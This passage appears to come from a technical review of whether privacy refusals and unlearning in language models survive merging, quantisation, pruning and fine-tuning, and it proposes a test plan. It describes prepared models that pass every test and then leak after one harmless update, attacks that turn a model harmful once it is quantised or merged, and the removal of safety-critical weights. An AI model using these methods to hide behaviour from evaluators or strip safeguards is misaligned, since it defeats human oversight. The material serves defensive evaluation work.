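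In a rough parallel, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards their base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell until they levelled off near the base model's. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen's staying between 60 and 62 percent. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any merge is at least as safe. Neither point helps Lindqvist if her address is in a base model that the company has not released.

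### Where the linear picture fails

A network passes the output of one layer through the weights of the next, so a refusal score is rarely proportional to the weights. Suppose one weight detects a request for contact details, a second turns the detection into a refusal, and the score is their product. Privacy training raises both weights from 0 to 1. An equal merge with a model where both are still 0 leaves each at 0.5, so the score is 0.25 rather than the 0.5 expected if it were proportional. If the score instead levels off as the weights grow, half of the change might produce nearly all of the effect.

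The accounting model may also change the score, because training on an unrelated task can affect the same directions in the weights as safety training. A λ of 0.7 therefore doesn't guarantee a particular score, and the company has to test the merged model.

Some merging methods, such as TIES-Merging, do more than add the models' weight changes together. TIES-Merging trims the smallest changes, then resolves cases where two models moved a weight in opposite directions. This could weaken refusals that depend on many tiny changes, like those DPO made in GPT-2. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

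### Merging and safety training

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on a model's misalignment along with its expertise. To preserve safety along with expertise, they generate synthetic examples of safe behaviour and of each model's speciality, and use both to optimise the merge. To apply this to private information, the company would add requests for addresses to the synthetic data, together with harmless requests that the model should answer.

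Later work uses merging to repair safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the changes from specialist training and those from alignment, and report safer specialist models that remain useful. *SafeMERGE* merges in a safety-aligned layer only where the fine-tuned layer has moved away from safe behaviour, as measured by cosine similarity.

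*AlignMerge* (2025) constrains merging to keep the result close to a safety-trained model without copying that model's blanket refusals. In some of its examples of ordinary merging, a toxicity classifier accepts the merged model's answers even though the model's internal activity has drifted away from the safe model's. Such a classifier would also accept a polite sentence containing Lindqvist's address. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place and that people can use the same arithmetic to remove safety training.

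Those studies measure general safety. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tests the disclosure of private information. It reports that five models trained with DPO or KTO disclosed at most 3.5 percent of the Enron test email addresses before merging with an untrustworthy model, and between 41.5 and 76 percent afterwards. The merge was a deliberate attack, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of merging with an accounting model that was not built to extract data.

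### Rounding to a grid

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy has only 16 possible values for each weight within a block, and takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. In the simplest method, the computer rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

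N is the number of bits, and the maximum is taken over the block of weights that share a step. If the largest weight in a block is 0.4, the 4-bit step is 0.05. If privacy training had moved a weight in that block from 0.237 to 0.241, 4-bit rounding would erase the change, because both values round to 0.25. With 8 bits the step is 0.003125, and the two values round to about 0.2375 and 0.2406, so the change survives.

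Rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others. A weight that moves from 0.223 to 0.227 crosses the boundary at 0.225, so its rounded value jumps from 0.20 to 0.25. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.004 crosses a boundary 8 percent of the time, and each crossing moves the rounded weight 12.5 times as far as training did. Rounding therefore preserves the average change over many weights but concentrates it in a few large jumps, so the loss of individual changes cannot fully explain why a model's behaviour reverts.

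*QUAIL* (2026) proposes that unlearning will fail after quantisation if most of its weight changes are smaller than half a quantisation step, because the quantised model will then behave like the quantised original. This is a rule of thumb, since a change below half a step can still cross a rounding boundary. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses the same threshold to count the edits that should survive 4-bit rounding in Llama-3.2-1B. More edits passed the threshold when they were concentrated in selected layers than when they were spread across the whole model.

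### Unlearning that quantisation reversed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They trained models to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, using gradient ascent or NPO. To protect other knowledge, some runs added ordinary training on a retain set, and others added a KL penalty on it. They then quantised the resulting models without further training.

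The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a passage from the forget set matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The retrained model learned only from the retain set, so its score is the reference for how a model should score without the forgotten texts.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
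| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 8 bits, the unlearned models barely changed. At 4 bits, both NPO models reproduced the news articles about as well as the quantised original. The model with the KL penalty also improved on questions about the retain set, from 33.3 to 48.8, so quantisation reversed both the forgetting and some of the damage from unlearning. The retrained model's scores stayed low. AWQ and GPTQ, more elaborate quantisers that use sample text to reduce the error, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

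Across the methods that protected the retain set, Zhang and colleagues report that models kept 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. The two percentages appear to have different baselines. In their worked example, gradient ascent on the novels, retention rises from 13 to about 89 percent. The 89 percent is the model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. Divided by the original's full-precision score of 99.8, it would be 76 percent.

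*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, also because of its choice of baseline. It gives a rise from about 13 to 54 percent on the news data, which matches the average continuation scores divided by the full-precision original's score. Dividing by the quantised original's score instead raises the 54 percent to 92. By the paper's measure, even the retrained model would count as retaining 36 percent of articles it never saw.

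*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites the main result as a recovery of "up to 83%" of sensitive information, but 83 percent is an average, and the texts were news articles and novels. This doesn't weaken the comparison in the table, where 4-bit rounding removed most of the benefit of unlearning.

### Explanations and newer tests

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small weight changes. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of at most 0.00001, roughly a tenth or less of ordinary training rates, to avoid harming the model. They argue that the original and unlearned models therefore round to nearly the same weights.

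Wang and colleagues emphasise the shape of the loss around an unlearned model. When they moved the weights a little, the loss on the forget set changed steeply, while the loss on the retain set changed much less. Forgetting may therefore work only very near the weights where training stopped, and rounding moves the model away from them. This would explain how behaviour can revert even though the average training change survives. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would test this. If the noise also brought the texts back, the steepness of the loss would be the better explanation.

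Both groups propose remedies, but these also lower scores on retain questions. Zhang and colleagues use a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For NPO with a KL penalty on the novels, this cut the 4-bit continuation score from 70.9 to 16.1 and the score on retain questions from 50.4 to 34.9. Wang and colleagues imitate rounding during unlearning and update only selected layers. On the news articles, their version of NPO with a KL penalty cut the 4-bit score on forget questions from 53.7 to 29.3. It also cut the retain score from 48.8 to 31.6, about where Zhang and colleagues' remedy left it.

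Newer unlearning methods can withstand quantisation better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, 4-bit quantisation raised the continuation score on news by 4.69 points, to only 5.79, and left the score on books almost unchanged at 0.87. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned material at 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. These are the inventors' own tests, but they show that 4-bit quantisation doesn't reverse every kind of unlearning.

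A short DPO run that teaches a model to refuse to give one person's address may also change the weights very little, so quantisation could plausibly weaken the refusal. Unlearning experiments can't show how often this happens, because they measure whether forgotten text returns rather than whether a model stops refusing.

### Refusals in 4-bit models

Audits of ordinary chat models have found different effects of quantisation on refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can weaken them or unintentionally strengthen them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes one audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some low-bit versions, but never by more than 3 points in Q4\_K\_M, a popular 4-bit format.

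Kaya compared three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters against their 4-bit versions. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 prompts designed to get round refusals, down from 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on these prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first few tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, its 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0 percent for the original. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

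To test whether the size of the rounding error was responsible, Kaya replaced it with random errors of the same size. Across six such versions of each affected model, the average effect was close to zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion, and reversing its sign reversed the estimated effect. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often, but its predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed, so a general quality check would probably miss the difference. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* gives one reason for such changes, which is that quantisers are designed to minimise the error in reproducing the original model's calculations, without measuring whether the quantised model still refuses.

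Kaya found no significant shift in refusal rates at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests, and advises developers to compare each quantised version with its original. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant answer, the 8-bit versions changed the judged outcome for between 3 and 10 percent of prompts, but changes from refusing to complying largely offset changes the other way. A single change to complying could still disclose Lindqvist's address, even if the average refusal rate stayed the same. Many of the prompts in this test were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a firm refusal should change less often.

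All these results concern ordinary quantisation. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which an attacker prepares a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. That risk depends mainly on whether the model's source is trustworthy.

### Setting weights to zero

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually those that contribute least to the model's calculations on sample text. One common way to score a weight's contribution is to multiply its size by the overall size of its inputs. A weight of 0.5 with an input size of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with an input size of 2 scores 0.2, so pruning removes the larger weight first.

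If the sample text contains no requests for private information, weights that matter only for refusing such requests, or only for recalling Lindqvist's address, may appear unimportant. Ordinary pruning could therefore weaken the refusal, the memory or both.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that weights important for safety but not for general ability made up about 3 percent of Llama-2 chat models. Removing these weights made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, but they kept most of their general ability. Removing the weights least important for safety made the models slightly harder to attack. The researchers chose both sets of weights for their effect on safety, which ordinary pruning does not do, so the experiment shows how concentrated refusals can be but not how often ordinary pruning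 would damage them.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation largely preserved a model's trustworthiness, a broad measure that includes privacy, while pruning half of the weights reduced it substantially. *Decomposed Trust* studied another compression method, which replaces each weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The compressed models generally leaked no more of their training data than the originals, but were worse at protecting personal information given to them in conversation.

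## What tests before an update can show about the model after it

Marta Lindqvist's company could ask its model for her email address in thousands of ways before training it on bookkeeping questions, and the model could refuse every time. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue that no such test, however long, can guarantee that the refusals will survive the update. Their proof relies on the fact that two models can give the same answer to every question and still react differently to the same training.

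### Two definitions of alignment

Bakman and colleagues start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made of an input x and an output y that the model should never give in response. In Lindqvist's case, O would pair every request for her address from someone not entitled to it with every answer that contains it. A model f<sub>θ</sub> is O-aligned if

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in O$$

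Ordinary tests check this condition, though only for the requests they include.

The second definition adds a dataset V, on which the developer updates the model. One step of gradient descent with step size α changes the weights to

$$\theta^{\alpha}_{+} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; V)$$

The model is V-robust O-aligned if it is O-aligned after this step for every α ≥ 0. Because α can be zero, a robust model must also be aligned before the update. The definition is lenient because it considers only one step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It is also strict, because it includes steps large enough to wreck the model.

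Both definitions assume that a model has one fixed output for each input, as it does under greedy decoding. If the model samples its answers, a tester also has to set an acceptable rate of disclosure.

### The same answers with different gradients

The two-weight model f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x illustrates the idea. It returns x for every input x whether its weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so no one can tell the two versions apart by their outputs.

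Now update both with one training example at x = 1. Write a for the step size multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so one step changes w₂ to w₂ − a·w₁ and w₁ to w₁ − a·w₂. With a at 0.05, the results are:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₂, w₁) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
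| Weights after | 0.95, 0.95 | 9.995, −0.4 |
| Output after | 0.90 | −4.00 |

Multiplying the new weights gives

$$f_{+}(1) = w_2 w_1 (1 + a^2) - a\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

Each model's answers show the product of its weights but not the sum of their squares, which is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second.

Suppose the forbidden output is −3.998, which is exactly what the second model outputs after a step of size a = 0.05. The first model's output after a step is (1 − a)², which is never negative, so it is robust for every step size. The two models would have identical results on every test before the update.

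Low-rank adapters have the same property because they affect the model only through the product BA. Making B ten times larger and A ten times smaller leaves every answer unchanged but changes how the next training step affects the adapter. Merging the adapter into the main weights removes this particular difference, because only the product remains.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem applies to any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update dataset, even a harmless one. It states that a model aligned before the update may not be aligned after it, and that no question-and-answer test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions. The proof shows that a robust network can have a counterpart that gives identical answers before the update but produces a chosen forbidden output after one step on that dataset.

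The formal version is narrower. It assumes that the network outputs a single number, the loss is the squared error, and the update changes only the last two linear layers, with at least two hidden units between them. It also assumes that the network makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient would be zero and nothing would change. The other conditions exclude special cases in which the update and the forbidden input are related in an unusually simple way.

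The two-weight example illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove it, because the example has only one hidden unit. When the product of its weights is 1, the sum of their squares is at least 2, so with a = 0.05 the output after the step is at most 0.9025. With two or more hidden units, the twin's output after the step can take any chosen value, above or below the original's.

Language models train with a different loss from the one in the theorem, and an update usually changes many layers. Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other losses, but they don't prove it. So the theorem is not strictly a proof about the company's chatbot, but it does give the company a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee.

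The second theorem concerns how much a network can conceal. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues state that if the hidden layer has h units, one update can bring out up to h − 1 chosen forbidden outputs at once. A layer with 4,096 units could therefore conceal 4,095 such outputs, though a wide network need not conceal any.

To test the prediction, they used specially prepared versions of Llama-3.2-3B with adapters of rank 2 to 16. They counted the random ten-token strings whose probability rose from at most 0.1 to at least 0.9 in one step. The maximum count rose roughly in proportion to the rank. They interpret this as evidence that larger models can hide more, but they varied the size of the adapter and kept the model the same.

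### The experiment with fictitious authors

In the privacy experiment, Bakman and colleagues used questions about the invented authors in TOFU, the unlearning benchmark, and treated some of the answers as private. They compared ordinary versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with versions they had prepared to be fragile. They trained each model for one step, with a step size of 0.0001. The main update used 32 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the others used different Alpaca instructions, instructions from Dolly, or school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows leakage, from 0 if the model revealed none of the private answers to 1 if it revealed all of them.

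| Model | Before | Main Alpaca set | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepared Llama | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Prepared Mistral | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.175 | 0 |

Before the update, the prepared models looked at least as private as the ordinary ones. One training step on harmless instructions then made them reveal all the private information. Their scores on questions about real authors and world facts hardly changed, so the leak was not a side effect of a general breakdown.

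The mathematics data produced no leakage at all. If a tester had tried only that update, both prepared models would have passed.

The effect also depended on the step size and the amount of private data. At a step size of 0.00001, Bakman and colleagues could not produce models that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it. With five times as much private data and a step size of 0.001, leakage in the prepared Llama rose only to 0.26. In their tests of refusals of harmful requests, which ran for up to 200 steps, the prepared Llama remained much less safe than before the update, but there is no such evidence for private information.

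Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.025, so the test probably had only about 40 questions. Another table gives a score of 0.25 for ordinary Llama after the smallest step, although its score was 0 after larger steps. The 0.25 may be a misprint for 0.025, which would be one question out of 40.

The ordinary models are a weaker control than they appear because the paper doesn't report that anyone had taught them about the invented authors. A model that never learned a fact can disclose it after an update only by guessing, which probably explains Mistral's 0.125. The experiment lacks the most useful comparison for Lindqvist's company, which would be a model that had learned about the authors, had then been trained with DPO or KTO to withhold the answers, and finally went through the same update.

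### How much a passed test is worth

The theorem and the experiment show that question-and-answer tests cannot certify that a model's behavior will survive an update. They don't show that normal DPO or KTO training produces models that fail after one harmless training step. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises naturally, but they think milder forms may, such as failure after many harmless steps. In other experiments, ordinary fine-tuning has weakened refusals.

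If 19 of 20 models trained in the same way kept their refusals through similar updates, a company can reasonably expect the next one to keep its refusals too. That evidence comes from the earlier models, and the company could not have got it by questioning the new model before its update. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown source has no such history.

The prepared language models were not identical to the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone preparing a fragile model could take any fixed benchmark into account. Testers should therefore keep some prompts unpublished. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) makes a separate argument about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. It also concludes that question-and-answer tests are informative but support only limited claims.

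### A test plan

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), current practice is to train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. An update changes the weights after the evaluation, so the company should test the updated model again before releasing it. The theorem does not prevent this test from measuring the updated model's current behavior, but it applies again before the next update. If a model learned continuously, there would be no obvious time to retest it.

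The company should compare four copies of the model:

| | Without the bookkeeping update | With the bookkeeping update |
|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | How much private information the model can recall | Whether the update itself changes recall |
| After refusal training | How well the refusals work | How much of the protection remains |

The top row provides the control that the experiment with invented authors lacked. If the model could never recall a record, not revealing it after the update is no evidence that the refusal lasted. The company can also train a test copy of the model on details of invented people, so that the company knows exactly what the copy has learned about them.

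The trial should use the same bookkeeping data, learning rate, number of steps and adapter settings as the planned update, and the company should also test a few variations. The subject of the data is a poor guide to its effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved safety in UltraMedical but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The company should also record every setting, because *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that earlier fine-tuning attacks were hard to compare when their data, batch sizes and other settings differed.

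Trial updates should be repeated with several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 checkpoints of fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. A Llama model fine-tuned with the same data and settings complied with 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another, although random sampling of answers added to the variation. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), changing the seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or dataset overturned earlier conclusions about two defences against malicious fine-tuning.

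If an update breaks the refusal in one run out of five, there is a 33 percent chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) that none of five runs will show the problem. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. If that is too expensive, the company should at least test the exact copy it plans to release, since good results from other seeds don't guarantee that copy's behaviour.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the questions in the fine-tuning data. This did far less damage than training on the original, human-written answers. The company could run the same control with its bookkeeping questions to see whether the new content or the training procedure caused a loss of refusals.

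The test needs requests in several languages and styles, including some that were not in the refusal training. Results from one set of prompts may be misleading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-8B on GSM8K made it look safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. The company should use the same prompts and sampling settings before and after the update, and include harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

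Each real record needs matching decoys, which are invented records that are equally easy to guess. Suppose the update raises the share of correct answers from 2 to 12 percent for real addresses and from 1 to 6 percent for decoys. Better guessing could account for about 5 of the 10 points gained on real addresses, and the other 5 would be evidence that the model has become better at recalling what it memorised.

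**Refusal and recall.** If a model refuses 95 percent of requests for private information and gives the correct information in 10 percent of its other responses, 1,000 requests produce only about five disclosures, too few to detect a moderate change. To measure recall separately, the tester can supply an opening such as "Her email address is" and compare the probability the model assigns to the real address with the probabilities it assigns to 99 decoys. If the real address ranks 40th before the update and second after it, the address has become easier to recover, even if the model still refuses every ordinary request.

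The company also needs to test whether the assistant still judges recipients correctly, which a test of memorised addresses cannot show. This requires scenarios in which the assistant uses someone's files to write messages, both to people who should get the information and to people who should not. After the update, the assistant should still give Lindqvist's street address to the courier but not to the stranger asking about the metronome.

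The company should set its limits for leakage and over-refusal before it sees the results. If it trains models with several seeds and picks the one with the best test score, it needs new prompts to evaluate that model. If the model leaks nothing in 500 independent requests, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. Five hundred paraphrases of a request about one person are not independent, so the company should also count how many different people's data the model disclosed.

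### What access to the weights adds

A customer who can fine-tune a model through an online service, without seeing its weights, can still run trial updates and question the results. With the weights, the company can also look for warning signs before an update. In the two-weight example, it would see at once that one model has weights of 10 and 0.1. For a real model, it can estimate how one small step on the new data would change the log-probability of Lindqvist's address y in response to a request x:

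$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx -\alpha\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;V)$$

A positive value is a sign that the step would make the address more likely. In the two-weight example, the same kind of estimate predicts output changes of −0.10 and −5.00, close to the actual changes of −0.0975 and −4.998. The estimate is less reliable for a full training run because the gradients change along the way, so the company would have to repeat the calculation during training.

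*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a related comparison to trace harmful behaviour to training data. It tests whether the gradients of a model's harmful answers are more similar to those of insecure code examples than to those of matched secure ones. A company might use this to find the bookkeeping examples most likely to weaken a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss within separate blocks of weights before and after harmless fine-tuning, which could help locate the change.

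Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, propose a score for fragility that requires no trial update. They compare the internal activity of an aligned model with that of its base model, and in each layer they find a direction along which activity varies much more in the aligned model. The score is

$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos_\ell|\big)$$

Here L is the number of layers, d<sub>ℓ</sub> measures how well the direction in layer ℓ separates harmful from harmless requests, and cos<sub>ℓ</sub> is that direction's cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction. The score is high when directions that differ from the usual one separate the requests well, especially in later layers. Lee and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of fragility.

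Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. After the largest update, six complied with all 50 harmful test requests, while Gemma-2-9B complied with 68 percent on average. Gemma had the lowest score of the five models that were safe at the start, but this match would have a one-in-five chance of occurring even if the scores were unrelated to durability. Gemma had also reached full compliance after some of the smaller updates. Lee and colleagues say that the score is not a calibrated forecast.

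The four models labelled as DPO-trained had the highest scores in a ranking of 16, but the models differed in size, family and training data, so the ranking cannot show whether DPO makes refusals fragile. The score was also calculated with harmful requests. To use it for private information, the company would have to recalculate it with requests for personal data and check whether it predicts the results of trial updates.

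## Methods for making the training last

Some kinds of training may make a refusal more likely to survive an update, though no test can guarantee that it will. Before the bookkeeping update, Marta Lindqvist's company could change the model's loss surface or its internal representations. It could also protect the refusals during the update, repair them afterwards, or train a new model on data without her address. Most tests of these methods concern hazardous knowledge, harmful requests or toxic language, so their results apply only partly to private information.

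### Training against the worst small change

A model that has stopped giving an answer may need only a small weight change to give it again. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget biology texts that could help someone build a weapon. They measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Random guessing scores about 0.75, so the model's score of 0.74 after NPO was nearly ideal. But one pass of ordinary training on 60 of the forgotten texts cut the score to 0.37, close to its level before unlearning.

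Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) prepares the model for such training by solving a minimum-maximum problem:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta) \Big]$$

Here ℓ<sub>f</sub> is the forget loss, which is low when the model no longer produces the forgotten material, and ℓ<sub>r</sub> is the loss on the data to keep. The inner maximization finds the weight change δ, of length at most ρ, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer minimization finds weights for which even this change undoes little of it.

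Suppose one setting of the weights has a forget loss of 0.1 that rises to 2.0 under the worst small change, and another has a forget loss of 0.3 that rises to 0.4. If their retain losses are equal, the first setting has the lower total loss in ordinary training, but the second has the lower total loss in SAM.

Nobody can search every possible δ, so SAM approximates the worst one by moving a distance ρ in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on steepness:

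$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{SAM}}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

The table gives unlearning effectiveness after further training on the forgotten texts.

| Further training | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 texts, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 20 texts, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 40 texts, one pass | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 60 texts, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 |

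SAM helped much more against repeated passes over the same 20 texts than against new texts. It also did better than plain NPO after training on 60 examples of news classification, school mathematics or film reviews. These tasks are closer to a bookkeeping update than the 20 texts are.

The formula guarantees little protection against real training. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. If this limit covers all 7 billion weights together, the average change per weight is about 0.0000001. The first step of Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, that step would move the model about 80 times further than ρ. The protection in the table is therefore an experimental result that doesn't follow from the formula. Increasing ρ is not an easy solution, because at 0.1 the method interfered with the unlearning.

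### Exact text returns more easily

Fan and colleagues also tested models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. After further training on some of the forgotten text, the models' ability to reproduce passages word for word recovered more than their ability to answer questions about the content.

This is discouraging for addresses and phone numbers, which are useful only if they are exact. Knowing a novel's plot is informative even without its wording, but a phone number with one wrong digit may reach the wrong person. Results on exact text are therefore a better guide to private information than results on general knowledge.

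Part of the difference may come from the test, because training on forgotten passages directly rewards their exact wording. A model can also score higher by recovering half of a long passage, whereas half an email address is often useless. None of these experiments measured whether short strings return. To judge whether SAM suits its needs, Lindqvist's company would have to count exact addresses in the model's output instead of asking general questions about the people concerned.

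### Plateaus around the trained model

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to make unwanted training slow. They start from an earlier idea based on the curvature of the loss. Steep curvature in one direction forces gradient descent to take small steps, which make slow progress in directions where the curvature is slight. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Under simplifying assumptions, the squared distance from the best weights after t steps is at most

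$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \times \text{the squared distance at the start}$$

After 100 steps, this limit is 37 percent of the initial value if κ is 100, and 99 percent if κ is 10,000. Because this is only an upper limit, training may progress much faster, so a high condition number alone does not guarantee protection. Nguyen and colleagues derive lower limits which show that the gradients of the unwanted loss must also be small. Their proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss and training on the full dataset at every step, neither of which describes ordinary language-model training.

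Their method, BECON, increases the condition number and also creates a plateau, an area where the unwanted loss is nearly flat. If g is the gradient of that loss L<sub>H</sub>, the plateau term penalises the improvement from one small step:

$$L_H(\theta)-L_H\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert g\rVert$$

BECON's penalty is similar to SAM's, but it flattens the ordinary prediction loss, which is what relearning reduces. SAM flattens the NPO loss, which becomes flatter anyway as an answer gets less likely. BECON may therefore have an advantage when the answer is already unlikely but would be easy to relearn.

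On the same biology test, plain NPO fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes of relearning, while NPO with BECON remained at 0.74. With 60 relearning samples, plain NPO scored 0.37 and NPO with BECON scored 0.64. In the earlier work, also with 60 samples, SAM scored 0.45 and plain NPO scored 0.37. That comparison favours BECON, but Nguyen and colleagues did not run the two methods side by side in this experiment. The relearning was also very short, because each weight update used four samples and one pass over 60 samples would take 15 updates.

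BECON, a method for preserving refusals, slowed the effect of harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it. With BECON, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on harmful answers gave harmful answers to 1 percent of test prompts after five passes through the training data, 27 percent after 20 passes and 53 percent after 100.

In the BECON test closest to a bookkeeping update, the model was trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems and no harmful examples. It then gave harmful answers to 1.86 percent of the prompts with BECON and 2.05 percent without it. Because the training did little damage even without BECON, the test shows almost nothing about whether BECON would help when training on harmless data does weaken refusals.

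### Rehearsing an attack

Tamper-resistant training goes beyond one small step and simulates a fine-tuning attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. They first apply a safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. They then repeatedly fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps and adjust the original so that the copy would remain safe:

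$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average safety loss after an attack, and the second protects the model's general ability. Calculating how every original weight affects the result of 64 steps would take too much computation. TAR instead computes the safety gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

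The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximize the attacker's loss, it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attack then recovered. Maximizing the uncertainty of the attacked model's predictions worked throughout the simulated attacks.

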